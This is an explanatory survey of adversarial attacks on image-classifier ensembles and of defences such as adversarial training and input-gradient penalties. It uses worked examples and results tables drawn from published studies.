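# Adversarial attacks on classifier ensembles and defences for their weakest members

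## What is a classifier ensemble, and how are classifiers attacked?

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "spam" or "legitimate" for an email. A classifier ensemble runs several classifiers, called its members, on the same input and combines their outputs into one answer. Engineers have used ensembles for decades because members tend to make different mistakes, so the combination is often more accurate than any one of them. Ensembles may also improve security, since an attacker who alters an input to fool one member may still fail to fool the others. Whether they do depends largely on the rule that combines the members' outputs and on how easily an attacker can fool the weakest member.

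Most of the evidence comes from neural networks that classify small images, often from the data sets MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains colour photographs in ten classes.

### From scores to an answer

For each input $x$ (for an image, a long list of pixel values) a network computes one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, and the network's answer is the class with the highest one. The softmax function turns logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that add up to one:

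$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes, so the classifier errs when the margin is negative.

Now take $M$ members, and write $f_m(x)$ for the logits of member $m$. Yu, Gao and Xu (2022), in *MORA*, treat three combination rules as one average with different contents. The ensemble answers with the class that has the largest entry in

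- averaging logits: $\frac{1}{M}\sum_m f_m(x)$
- averaging probabilities: $\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mathrm{softmax}(f_m(x))$
- voting: $\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mathrm{vote}(f_m(x))$, where $\mathrm{vote}$ puts a 1 at the member's top class and 0 elsewhere.

A randomised ensemble works differently, since it consults a single member for each query. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, define it by the probability $\alpha_m$ of drawing member $m$, with the draw independent of the input so that an attacker cannot influence it. On an input $x$ with correct class $y$, its expected accuracy is

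$$\sum_m \alpha_m \, \mathbb{1}\{\text{member } m \text{ answers } y \text{ on } x\}$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the statement holds and 0 otherwise.

The choice of rule matters when members disagree. Suppose three members classify an input into one of two classes, and their logit margins for the correct class are +2, +2 and −6. The average margin is −0.67, so an ensemble that averages logits is wrong even though two of its members are right. Softmax converts the margins into probabilities of 0.88, 0.88 and 0.002 for the correct class. Their mean is 0.59, so averaging probabilities gives the right answer. Voting does too, and a member picked uniformly at random is right two times in three. Logits have no upper limit but probabilities do, which is why the one very confident error outweighs the two moderate successes when logits are averaged but not when probabilities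 are.

### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately and slightly altered so that a classifier that handled the original correctly gets the altered version wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave what became a standard demonstration. They changed each pixel value in a photograph by at most 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. This changed the classification given by GoogLeNet, a large image classifier of the time.

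The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the maximum size of the change $\delta$, measured by a chosen norm. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it allows large changes to a few pixels if the others barely change. The same change can have very different sizes in the two norms. For example, shifting each of the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.01 gives an $\ell_\infty$ size of 0.01 and an $\ell_2$ size of about 0.55.

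Goodfellow and colleagues explained that such small changes are powerful because their effects add up. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, an attacker who moves every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by $\varepsilon m n$. The shift grows with the number of inputs, even though no input changes by more than $\varepsilon$. They argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

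### One step of an attack

Most attacks use the input gradient to find a harmful change. This gradient is the derivative of some quantity with respect to the input, and it gives the direction and rate at which the quantity responds to a small change in each pixel. The quantity may be the margin, which the attacker wants to lower. More often it is the loss $L$, which training reduces and which grows as the model gives less probability to the correct class.

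The attack that most later work takes as its baseline is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step of it, for an $\ell_\infty$ budget, as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $x^t$ is the altered image after $t$ steps, $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient at each pixel, so each step changes every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then moves any pixel that is more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value back to the edge of the allowed range. Under an $\ell_2$ budget, the attack steps along the gradient scaled to unit length and projects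 onto an $\ell_2$ ball around the original image. Runs usually start at a random point within the budget, and careful evaluators restart them several times.

Working with single networks, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that an attacker using only gradients would rarely do much better, though they allowed that isolated points with much higher loss might exist. An attacker can also run PGD on an ensemble by treating its combined output as the output of one large network, but Yu and colleagues found that standard attacks used this way substantially overstate how robust ensembles are.

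All of this assumes white-box access, meaning the attacker knows the models and their parameters and can compute gradients. With black-box access, the attacker has none of this information. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (Zimmer and Karame, 2025) divides black-box attacks into two kinds. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a surrogate model, attacks it with white-box methods, and submits the resulting inputs to the target. In a query attack, the attacker sends inputs to the target and learns from its replies, which may contain the scores for every class or only the predicted label.

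### What robust accuracy measures

Researchers report the strength of a defence as robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier still gets right after a stated attack within a stated budget. An attack can fail on an input because no adversarial example exists within the budget or because the attack missed one. The input counts as correct in both cases. Robust accuracy is therefore only an upper bound on the accuracy under the best possible attack, and the bound is loose when the attack is weak.

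Even a sound defence can be much more accurate against transfer attacks than against white-box attacks. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attacks and more than 64% against weaker transfer attacks. An evaluator who tried only transfer attacks would have overstated its robustness by about 18 percentage points.

One remedy is to run several attacks and count an input as safe only if none of them succeeds. AutoAttack, a widely used test, does this, and Yu and colleagues describe it as combining an ensemble of diverse attacks. Here, as in the term "attack ensemble", "ensemble" means a set of attacks, not a combination of classifiers. Writers also use the word for the set of surrogate models that some attackers keep, as in the Common Weakness attack that Zimmer and Karame use.

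### Transfer, training and misleading gradients

An input made to fool one model tends to fool others too. This is called transfer, and it is the main reason to doubt that extra members help. If every adversarial example transferred perfectly, ten members would protect no better than one. In practice transfer is partial, and it is often stronger in one direction than the other. Goodfellow and colleagues compared an ordinary MNIST network with one they had trained to resist attack. The resistant network misclassified 19.6% of the adversarial examples made on the ordinary network, while the ordinary network misclassified 40.9% of those made on the resistant one.

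The hardening method was adversarial training: produce attacked inputs during training and teach the model to classify them correctly. It cut the error rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, though only against the one-step attack used in the training. Mądry and colleagues put PGD in its place and stated the aim as a problem with two nested parts,

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

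in which the attacker picks the worst change $\delta$ for each input and the trainer picks parameters $\theta$ that keep the resulting loss low on average. Zimmer and Karame still rank adversarial training as the standard defence in 2025. It is expensive, because every training step includes an attack, and it usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. These costs are a large part of the appeal of ensembles, which seemed to promise robustness without them.

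A defence can also look strong because of gradient masking, where the gradients that attacks follow vanish or point the wrong way even though adversarial examples remain close by. Voting is a simple example. A vote changes only when a member switches its answer, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives PGD no direction to follow. Yu and colleagues get round this by replacing each vote with a steep but smooth softmax during the attack only. This is an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for the particular defence under test. Even nominally adaptive tests may miss weaknesses. Dbouk and Shanbhag note that Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen published defences in 2020, most of which had come with adaptive evaluations by their own designers.

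### Where the hope in ensembles came from

The idea that several classifiers might be harder to evade than one predates the work on adversarial images. *Adversarial Pattern Classification Using Multiple Classifiers and Randomisation* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2008) modelled spam filtering as a game in which the filter picks its decision boundary at random from a set the spammer knows. In its example, two boundaries are equally likely, and getting a message through is worth 5 to the spammer. Changing the message to pass only the first boundary reduces his payoff by 3, and changing it to pass both reduces his payoff by 6. A spammer who knew that the first boundary was in use would make the first change and gain 2. Without that knowledge, he expects 0.5 × 5 − 3 = −0.5 from the first change and 5 − 6 = −1 from the second, so he leaves the message alone and the filter catches it.

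The penalty for making a change deters this spammer. Attackers in the later image literature face no penalty for changes within the budget, so a change that works half the time is still worth making.

Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2009), in *Evade Hard Multiple Classifier Systems*, analysed why and how combined classifiers might resist evasion. In *Multiple classifier systems under attack* (2010), they examined whether training linear members on random samples of the data, or on random subsets of the features, would spread the weights more evenly. If it did, a few words would no longer decide the outcome, so a spammer would have to alter many.

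For neural networks the early signs were poor. Goodfellow and colleagues had already remarked in 2014 that averaging models does not significantly reduce vulnerability. The first systematic test came from He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, who asked whether several weak defences add up to a strong one. They took three combinations:

- Feature squeezing coarsens the image in two ways, by using fewer colour levels and by smoothing, and raises an alarm if the classifier's output differs too much between versions.
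- The specialists ensemble has one MNIST classifier for all ten digits and twenty for subsets of them, and treats disagreement as a sign of attack.
- The third combination joins three unrelated detectors and rejects an input if any of them objects.

He and colleagues then built an adaptive white-box attack for each combination and measured the average $\ell_2$ size of the changes it needed.

| Combined defence | Data | No defence | Strongest component alone | Combination |
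|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 |
| Specialists | MNIST | 1.38 | not reported | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | not reported | 0.18 |

The attack succeeded on every image tried against feature squeezing and the specialists. The combinations did increase the distortion needed, by about 81% for the specialists and about 60% for the detectors, but He and colleagues judged the changes still too small to count as protection. Oddly, the combination in the second row appears to need less distortion to beat than one of its own parts. The most likely reason is that the attack on colour reduction alone, which had to work around the zero gradients that rounding produces, missed smaller changes that would have succeeded. As with robust accuracy, a better attack can only lower the measured distortion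 and make the defence look worse.

He and colleagues suspected that transfer was the cause and tested this on the three detectors, which are named after their designers. Inputs made to fool the Gong or the Metzen detector also fooled the Feinman detector 96% and 92% of the time, respectively. Inputs made to fool the Feinman detector fooled the other two only 21% and 18% of the time. The Feinman detector therefore added little to the other two, because inputs that fooled either of them usually fooled it too.

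Researchers continued to build ensemble defences after this result. *Strength in Numbers* (2018) built ensembles from adversarially trained members, and in 2019 several groups began to train members together so that their predictions or gradients would differ and attacks would transfer less. *ATHENA* (2020) instead used many members, each of which classifies its own transformed copy of the image. The reasoning was that a large and varied set of transformations might cope with every kind of attack, while two or three cannot. However, a large number of members alone gives little protection against a white-box attacker. The specialists ensemble already had 21 members, and He and colleagues beat it by minimising the sum of one penalty term for each member that could recognise the target digit.

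## Why is a member with a large input gradient cheaper to fool?

The size of the input change needed to fool a member depends on its margin and on how quickly changing the input can reduce that margin. The size of the margin's input gradient measures this rate. If two members have the same margin, the one with the larger gradient needs the smaller change. But margins differ a good deal between members and between inputs, so the member with the largest gradient may not be the easiest to fool.

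### The cost of fooling a linear model

Take a linear classifier with two classes, whose margin on an input $x$ is $\mu(x) = w \cdot x + b$. A change $\delta$ to the input alters the margin by $w \cdot \delta$. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\varepsilon$, the attacker's best change is $-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model, and it lowers the margin by $\varepsilon$ times the $\ell_1$ norm of $w$ (the sum of the absolute weights). Under an $\ell_2$ budget, the best change points in the opposite direction to $w$ and lowers the margin by $\varepsilon$ times the $\ell_2$ norm of $w$.

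Mathematicians call $\ell_1$ the dual norm of $\ell_\infty$, while $\ell_2$ is its own dual. In general, the dual norm $\|w\|_*$ is the largest value that $w \cdot \delta$ can take when $\delta$ has size 1. The classifier reaches its decision boundary when $\varepsilon \|w\|_*$ equals the margin, which gives

$$\text{attack cost} = \frac{\mu(x)}{\|\nabla_x \mu(x)\|_*}$$

For a linear model, the margin divided by the dual norm of the gradient is exactly the size of the smallest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary, because the gradient is $w$ everywhere. With weights 3 and −4 and a margin of 2, that size is 2/7, or about 0.29, in the $\ell_\infty$ norm and 2/5 in the $\ell_2$ norm.

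With more than two classes there is a boundary for each rival class, and the attacker heads for the nearest. Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, write the $\ell_2$ cost as

$$\min_{k \ne y} \frac{z_y(x) - z_k(x)}{\|\nabla_x z_y(x) - \nabla_x z_k(x)\|_2}$$

where $z_y$ is the logit of the correct class. Dbouk and Shanbhag use the same expression with the dual norm for any $\ell_p$ budget. The nearest boundary need not belong to the runner-up. A rival that trails by 2 with a gradient difference of 10 is 0.2 away, while one that trails by 3 with a gradient difference of 30 is only 0.1 away.

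### How curvature spoils the estimate

A neural network's gradient changes from point to point, so for networks the formula is only a local estimate. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, added a term $\omega(\varepsilon)$ for the error. Applied to the margin, it is the largest amount by which the margin can fall below the straight-line prediction when the input changes by at most $\varepsilon$. No adversarial example exists within $\varepsilon$ if

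$$\frac{\mu(x) - \omega(\varepsilon)}{\|\nabla_x \mu(x)\|_*} \ge \varepsilon$$

Suppose a member has a margin of 2 and a gradient norm of 20, and the perturbation budget is 8/255, or about 0.031, on pixel values from 0 to 1. To first order, a perturbation of that size can lower the margin by at most 0.63. If curvature can lower it by more than the remaining 1.37, the inequality fails and the member may be vulnerable, even though the first-order estimate of the perturbation needed to fool it is 0.1, about three times the budget.

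Nobody can compute $\omega$ exactly for a network of realistic size. Finlay and Oberman estimated it from samples and called the resulting bounds heuristic. For one of their CIFAR-10 networks, the estimate implied an error rate of at most 55.3% at 8/255, but their attacks reached 58.7%.

Gradients often grow as an attack moves the input. Jakubovitz and Giryes measured the Jacobian of an undefended MNIST network, which is the matrix of all its logits' input gradients. The average norm was 0.14 at the original digits and 0.19 at the digits altered by DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly steps towards the nearest boundary, using the formula above to estimate where it is. The network was therefore easier to fool than its gradients at the original digits would indicate.

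Curvature can also make a steep gradient of little use to a one-step attack. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, examined a CIFAR-10 network trained on one-step attacks with a budget of 16/255. At 8/255, the network classified 77% of the images correctly after a one-step attack, but none after PGD, which recomputes the gradient at each step. Gomes plotted the loss along the gradient of networks like this one and found that it rose sharply beside the image and then fell again, so a single long step overshot the peak.

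### Does the largest gradient mark the easiest target?

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Adversarial Examples by Negative Correlation Ensemble*, assume that it does. Their defence trains members to have balanced gradient sizes, on the ground that a white-box attacker "can easily attack the classifiers with the largest gradient magnitude". The gradient they mean is that of the loss, which differs from the margin's gradient in an important way. With two classes the loss is $L = \log(1 + e^{-\mu})$, the probability of the correct class is $p = 1/(1 + e^{-\mu})$, and differentiating gives

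$$\nabla_x L = -(1 - p)\,\nabla_x \mu$$

The loss gradient shrinks towards zero as the member becomes more confident, even if its margin is steep. With more than two classes, the loss gradient is a sum of the gradient differences for the rival classes, each weighted by that rival's probability, so high confidence shrinks it too.

The four members below are invented to show the effect. All norms are dual norms, and the costs are first-order estimates.

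| Member | Margin | Probability of correct class | Norm of margin gradient | Norm of loss gradient | Attack cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 88% | 100 | 11.9 | 0.02 |
| B | 12 | 99.999% | 400 | 0.002 | 0.03 |
| C | 9.21 | 99.99% | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.009 |
| D | 1 | 73% | 20 | 5.4 | 0.05 |

B's margin gradient is four times as large as A's, but B takes a larger perturbation to fool because its margin is six times as large. The loss gradient is an even worse guide to how easily a member can be fooled. C needs the smallest perturbation of the four members and D needs the largest, yet C's loss gradient is about one fiftieth of D's. An attacker who ranked the members by loss gradient would try A and D before C.

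Neither the margin gradient nor the loss gradient is enough on its own to determine how easily a member can be fooled. Multiplying all of a member's logits by ten leaves its predictions unchanged, and the same input changes still fool it, but its margin and margin gradient both grow tenfold. Its loss gradient usually shrinks because the member is more confident.

Luo and colleagues' claim is true when the members have equal margins on the input and the straight-line estimate holds as far as the boundary. With two classes, equal margins mean equal values of $1 - p$, so both gradients then rank the members in order of attack cost. It is roughly true for members with similar confidence. (In an ensemble that averages logits, a steep member also moves the combined score more, whatever its own margin.)

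Trained networks show the same problem as the invented members. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Ross and Doshi-Velez, 2017) tests defensive distillation, which divides a network's logits by a constant, here 50, during training and omits the division afterwards. The softmax then receives logits fifty times larger than in training, so the network assigns almost all the probability to one class. On MNIST and on notMNIST, a similar set of images of letters, the loss gradients vanished to the point that a one-step attack usually left the image unchanged. When the attack instead used the loss for a chosen wrong class, the gradients of the same networks became enormous and the attack worked. Changes computed on other models also fooled the distilled networks.

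When one compares whole models, those with larger loss gradients tend to be more vulnerable. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) measured publicly available classifiers on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. The average $\ell_1$ norm of the loss gradient was 3,892 for an ordinary Swin-B, a vision transformer, and 37 for an adversarially trained one.

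The evidence for individual images is harder to interpret. An ordinary ResNet-50, an older kind of image network, withstood ten steps of PGD on 0.25% of the images. Its loss gradient averaged 0.03 on those images and 3,021 on the rest. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues treat this contrast as support for the link between small gradients and robustness, but AutoAttack fooled the same network on every image. The network was probably so confident on the images that withstood PGD that the attack had almost no gradient to follow.

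### Do smaller gradients make a single model robust?

If steepness makes a model cheap to fool, one remedy is to penalise it during training. Ross and Doshi-Velez minimised

$$L(x, y) + \lambda\, \|\nabla_x L(x, y)\|_2^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Drucker and LeCun had introduced this objective in the early 1990s, under the name double backpropagation, to improve accuracy on new data. Its cost comes from having to differentiate a gradient, which slightly more than doubled the training time per batch in Ross and Doshi-Velez's experiments. Adversarial training roughly tripled it.

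Ross and Doshi-Velez trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, notMNIST and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). Against one-step attacks transferred from other models, the penalised networks generally did better than adversarially trained ones once the budget exceeded the 0.3 used in adversarial training. But they had chosen $\lambda$ by its performance against transferred attacks, which favours this result. They also conceded that the penalised networks "seem vulnerable to white-box attacks". Adversarial examples made on the penalised networks fooled all the other models equally well, so a penalised network would make a good surrogate for an attacker.

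In a small study, 11 people viewed MNIST digits altered by an attack that could keep changing pixels until it fooled the network. They judged 16.4% of the altered digits to be most plausibly the digit the attacker was aiming for when the attack was on a penalised network, against 2.0% for an ordinary one. Fooling the penalised network seems to have required changes large enough to alter what people saw.

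Jakubovitz and Giryes penalised the norm of the logits' Jacobian instead. A network can shrink its loss gradient by becoming more confident, but it cannot reduce this penalty that way. Jakubovitz and Giryes also derived a lower bound on the first-order estimate of the perturbation size needed to fool the network. The bound is the smallest gap between the correct logit and a rival, divided by $\sqrt{2}$ times the Jacobian's norm. Reducing the norm therefore raises this bound as long as the gap does not shrink with it. They applied the penalty in a second phase of training, after the network had learned the task. They then measured the $\ell_2$ norm of the perturbation DeepFool needed, relative to that of the image.

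| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 20.7% | 1.21% |
| Adversarial training | 22.4% | 1.23% |
| Loss-gradient penalty | 23.4% | 1.43% |
| Jacobian penalty | 34.2% | 3.42% |
| Jacobian penalty with adversarial training | 36.3% | 6.03% |

Accuracy on unaltered images barely changed. The apparently large gains may be overstated, because DeepFool searches using the same first-order estimate that the penalty is designed to improve, and it stops at the first error. The study's other two attacks were a one-step attack and one that changes a single pixel at a time. All three were weaker than PGD with many steps.

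Gomes later tested Jacobian penalties with AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, using an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. Robust accuracy was between 4% and 10%, depending on the strength of the penalty, compared with 27.5% for PGD adversarial training. The strongest penalty also left the network slightly less accurate on unaltered images than adversarial training did, at 63.5% compared with 66%. All the accuracies are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests a sample of only about 200 images, but the gap in robust accuracy is too wide to be sampling error. White-box PGD beat a black-box attack on these networks, as expected without gradient masking. The penalty had given them a little real robustness. CURE, a defence that penalises the curvature of the loss, had 33.5% robust accuracy in the same test.

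Finlay and Oberman got better results from the loss gradient by computing the penalty differently. They took a short step $h$ from the image in the gradient's direction $d$ and compared the losses at the two ends:

$$\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_2^2 \approx \left(\frac{L(x + hd) - L(x)}{h}\right)^2$$

Estimating the gradient penalty from the change in loss over a short step in direction $d$ avoids differentiating a gradient. It also discourages some curvature, because the loss must stay low a short distance from the image as well as at the image itself. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, replacing $d$ with the scaled signs of the gradient turns the penalty into one on the $\ell_1$ norm. In tests, 1,000 images were attacked with PGD and three other methods, one of which used no gradients, and the best attack result was kept for each image. The penalised CIFAR-10 network kept 41.3% accuracy at 8/255 after 5.2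 hours of training, compared with 54.0% after 12.1 hours for an adversarially trained network.

Finlay and Oberman described adversarial training as only about 5 points better. That is true of the network they trained on attacks of 2/255, but the one trained for the full budget was almost 13 points better. Their test also predates AutoAttack, so 41.3% may be somewhat too high.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggested that the mixed record stems from ReLU, an activation function used in many image networks that replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values alone. A ReLU network's input gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off, which makes a gradient penalty hard to minimise. They replaced ReLU in a ResNet-50 with GeLU, a smooth function of similar shape, and trained both versions with a penalty on the $\ell_1$ norm of the loss gradient. They then applied the same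 penalty to a Swin transformer, which already uses smooth activations.

| Test | Penalty: unaltered images | Penalty: under attack | Adversarial training: unaltered images | Adversarial training: under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gomes, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 63.5% | 10.0% | 66.0% | 27.5% |
| Finlay and Oberman, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.0% | 41.3% | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, ResNet-50 with ReLU, ImageNet, 4/255 | 16.9% | 6.8% | 59.5% | 31.6% |
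| Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, ResNet-50 with GeLU, ImageNet, 4/255 | 60.3% | 30.0% | 59.3% | 32.6% |
| Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, Swin transformer, ImageNet, 4/255 | 77.8% | 51.6% | 77.2% | 56.1% |

Smoothness cannot be the whole explanation, since Finlay and Oberman's networks used ReLU and still became more robust. Their finite step may have helped, because comparing the loss at two points does not require a smooth gradient. The ImageNet result is still the strongest evidence that small gradients can make a model robust. It was measured with AutoAttack, which includes a black-box attack. The penalised transformer's accuracy also fell smoothly towards zero as the allowed perturbation grew, as expected without gradient masking. Training with the penalty took about 63% as long per batch as adversarial training.

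The penalty acts only at the original images, and it fell further behind adversarial training as the attacker's budget grew. The transformer trained with the penalty trailed its adversarially trained counterpart by 0.4 points at a budget of 1/255, by 1.2 at 2/255 and by 4.5 at 4/255. The two smallest gaps may understate the penalty's disadvantage, because the adversarially trained model was trained against attacks of 4/255 and might have done better at the smaller budgets if trained for them.

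## How many members must an attacker fool, and which ones?

Depending on the combination rule, fooling one member may be enough to beat the ensemble or may gain the attacker almost nothing. Under rules that count members' votes, the attacker must also find a group of members that a single change to the input can fool together. This is easy in an ensemble of three, but no known method does it efficiently for every large ensemble.

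### One example under four rules

Take an input with two values, two possible classes and three linear members, invented for the purpose, which all classify the input correctly with a margin of 1. If the attacker changes the input by $\delta = (\delta_1, \delta_2)$, the margins become

- A: $1 + 10\,\delta_1$, with gradient (10, 0)
- B: $1 + 2\,\delta_2$, with gradient (0, 2)
- C: $1 - 1.6\,\delta_1$, with gradient (−1.6, 0).

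Fooling the three members individually takes perturbations of $\ell_2$ size 1/10 = 0.1, 1/2 = 0.5 and 1/1.6 = 0.625. A errs when $\delta_1$ is below −0.1 and C errs when it is above 0.625, so no perturbation of any size fools both. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) and *Robustness Verification for Classifier Ensembles* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2020) both begin with a pair of members that conflict in this way.

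A majority vote fails when two members err. The attacker can fool both A and B with the change (−0.1, −0.5), whose size is $\sqrt{0.01 + 0.25}$ = 0.510. Fooling B and C takes a change of size 0.800, so A and B are the better pair to attack.

If the ensemble averages logits, only the sum of the margins matters. This sum is the linear function $3 + 8.4\,\delta_1 + 2\,\delta_2$, so the smallest perturbation that brings it to zero has length 3 divided by the length of (8.4, 2), or 0.347. At that point A's margin is −2.38, while B and C are still right with margins of 0.84 and 1.54. The attacker has pushed A more than three times as far as it takes to fool it, because A's negative margin has to cancel the positive margins of B and C.

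Averaging probabilities has no such simple formula, but a numerical search gives a minimum perturbation of 0.462, again with only A wrong. A randomised ensemble that picks each member a third of the time loses a third of its accuracy on this input at 0.1, when A becomes wrong, and another third at 0.510. It never loses the last third, because A and C cannot both be wrong.

| Combination rule | Cheapest change that works | Members wrong | Attack cost |
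|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick (first loss of accuracy) | (−0.10, 0) | A | 0.100 |
| Averaged logits | (−0.34, −0.08) | A | 0.347 |
| Averaged probabilities | (−0.34, −0.31) | A | 0.462 |
| Majority vote | (−0.10, −0.50) | A and B | 0.510 |

With more than two classes, an attack's success also depends on which wrong answers the members give. Suppose two members have logits (2, 3, 0) and (2, 0, 3), and the first class is correct. Both members are wrong, but their average is (2, 1.5, 1.5), so the ensemble is right. Voting can also give the right answer when most members are wrong. If three of five members err and choose three different classes, the correct class still wins with two votes. An averaging ensemble can err only if at least one member does, because if every member gives the correct class its highest logit, the average does too.

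### Gradient size counts twice

Dividing all of A's logits by 5 shrinks its margin to 0.2 and its gradient to (2, 0). A perturbation of size 0.1 still fools A, but the sum of the margins is now $2.2 + 0.4\,\delta_1 + 2\,\delta_2$, and the smallest perturbation that fools the logit-averaging ensemble grows from 0.347 to 1.079. The attacker can no longer succeed by fooling A alone and has to fool B as well.

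A member's gradient therefore matters in two ways. One is its size relative to the member's own margin, as for a single model. The other, in an ensemble that averages logits, is its absolute size, which is the member's weight in the combined gradient. For linear members and two classes, the ensemble's cost is

$$\frac{\sum_m \mu_m(x)}{\left\|\sum_m \nabla_x \mu_m(x)\right\|_*}$$

so a member with large logits contributes heavily to both the numerator and the denominator. The direction of the gradients counts too. C's gradient cancels 1.6 of A's 10, and if it were larger it would cancel more.

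| Combination rule | A's logits divided by 5 | A's logits unchanged | A's logits multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged logits | 1.079 | 0.347 | 0.122 |
| Averaged probabilities | 0.985 | 0.462 | 0.150 |
| Majority vote | 0.510 | 0.510 | 0.510 |
| Random pick (first loss) | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

As member A's logits grow, the effort needed to fool an ensemble that averages logits approaches the effort needed to fool A alone. Scaling the logits does not affect voting or picking a member at random. Voting is still not always the safest rule, because when A's logits are scaled down, fooling either kind of averaging takes about twice as much effort as fooling the vote.

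Averaging probabilities limits the influence of one very confident member, but only weakly in a small ensemble. Suppose there are two classes, and one of three members assigns the wrong class a probability of 1 while the other two assign the right class 0.7. The right class then averages (0 + 0.7 + 0.7)/3 = 0.47, and the ensemble is wrong. In an ensemble of $M$, the other members need an average confidence above $M/(2M-2)$ in the right class to outweigh such a member. That is 75% for three members, 62.5% for five and about 56% for ten. B and C start at 73%, just short of the 75% they need, which is why multiplying A's logits by ten makes the ensemble almost as easy to fool under this rule as under averaged logits.

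### Which set of members is cheapest?

For the rules that count members, let $S$ be a set of members and define its joint cost as the size of the smallest change that fools all of them:

$$c(S) = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mu_m(x + \delta) \le 0 \ \text{ for every } m \in S$$

with $c(S) = \infty$ if no such change exists. An attacker facing a two-class majority vote wants the set with the lowest $c(S)$ among those with more than half the members. Against a randomised ensemble that draws member $m$ with probability $\alpha_m$, the attacker has a fixed budget and wants

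$$\max_{S} \ \sum_{m \in S} \alpha_m \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(S) \le \varepsilon$$

Dbouk and Shanbhag pose the same problem, which is to minimise the expected accuracy within the budget. They call a change adversarial if it lowers the expected accuracy at all, so fooling one member counts as a success.

A set costs at least as much as its most expensive member, and often more. How much more depends on the directions of the gradients. For two linear members with separate costs $c_1 \le c_2$ under $\ell_2$, and an angle $\theta$ between their margin gradients, the joint cost is $c_2$ when $\cos\theta \ge c_1/c_2$. The change that fools the more expensive member then fools the other along the way. At wider angles it is

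$$\frac{\sqrt{c_1^2 + c_2^2 - 2c_1c_2\cos\theta}}{\sin\theta}$$

If fooling one member takes a perturbation of size 0.3 and fooling another takes 0.4, a single perturbation of size 0.4 can fool both when their gradients point the same way. The required size rises to 0.5 when the gradients are at a right angle, 0.70 at 120° and 1.35 at 150°. If the gradients point in opposite directions, no perturbation can fool both.

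For this reason, the members that are easiest to fool one at a time may not be the easiest to fool together. If B's gradient in the example is reduced to (0, 1.25), fooling B alone takes a change of size 0.8. A and C are now the two easiest members to fool separately, but they are the pair that no single change can fool together. To win a majority vote, the attacker has to fool B, the hardest of the three, and fooling A and B together takes a change of size 0.806.

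Building the set one member at a time can also fail. With the original members and a budget of 0.65, an attacker who starts with C can't add A, because A conflicts with C, and can't add B, because fooling B and C together requires 0.800. Starting with A would have let the attacker add B, since fooling A and B together requires 0.510.

*Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (Perdomo and Singer, 2019) states that a budget larger than the smallest change needed to fool each member separately guarantees a change that fools them all. This guarantee fails in the example because A and C conflict, even though any budget above 0.625 meets the condition.

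Choosing which members to fool is simple if each reads a separate part of the input. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks* (2023) uses a voting ensemble in which every feature belongs to exactly one member, so a change aimed at one member leaves the others untouched. If changes are measured by the number of features altered (the $\ell_0$ norm), the sizes of the changes needed to fool each member add up. Under $\ell_2$ their squares add up, as they did for A and B. Under $\ell_\infty$ the joint change is only as large as the largest separate change, because altering more features by the same amount does not increase the norm. In all three norms, the attacker can rank the members by the size of the change each requires, then fool as many as the vote requires, starting with the smallest.

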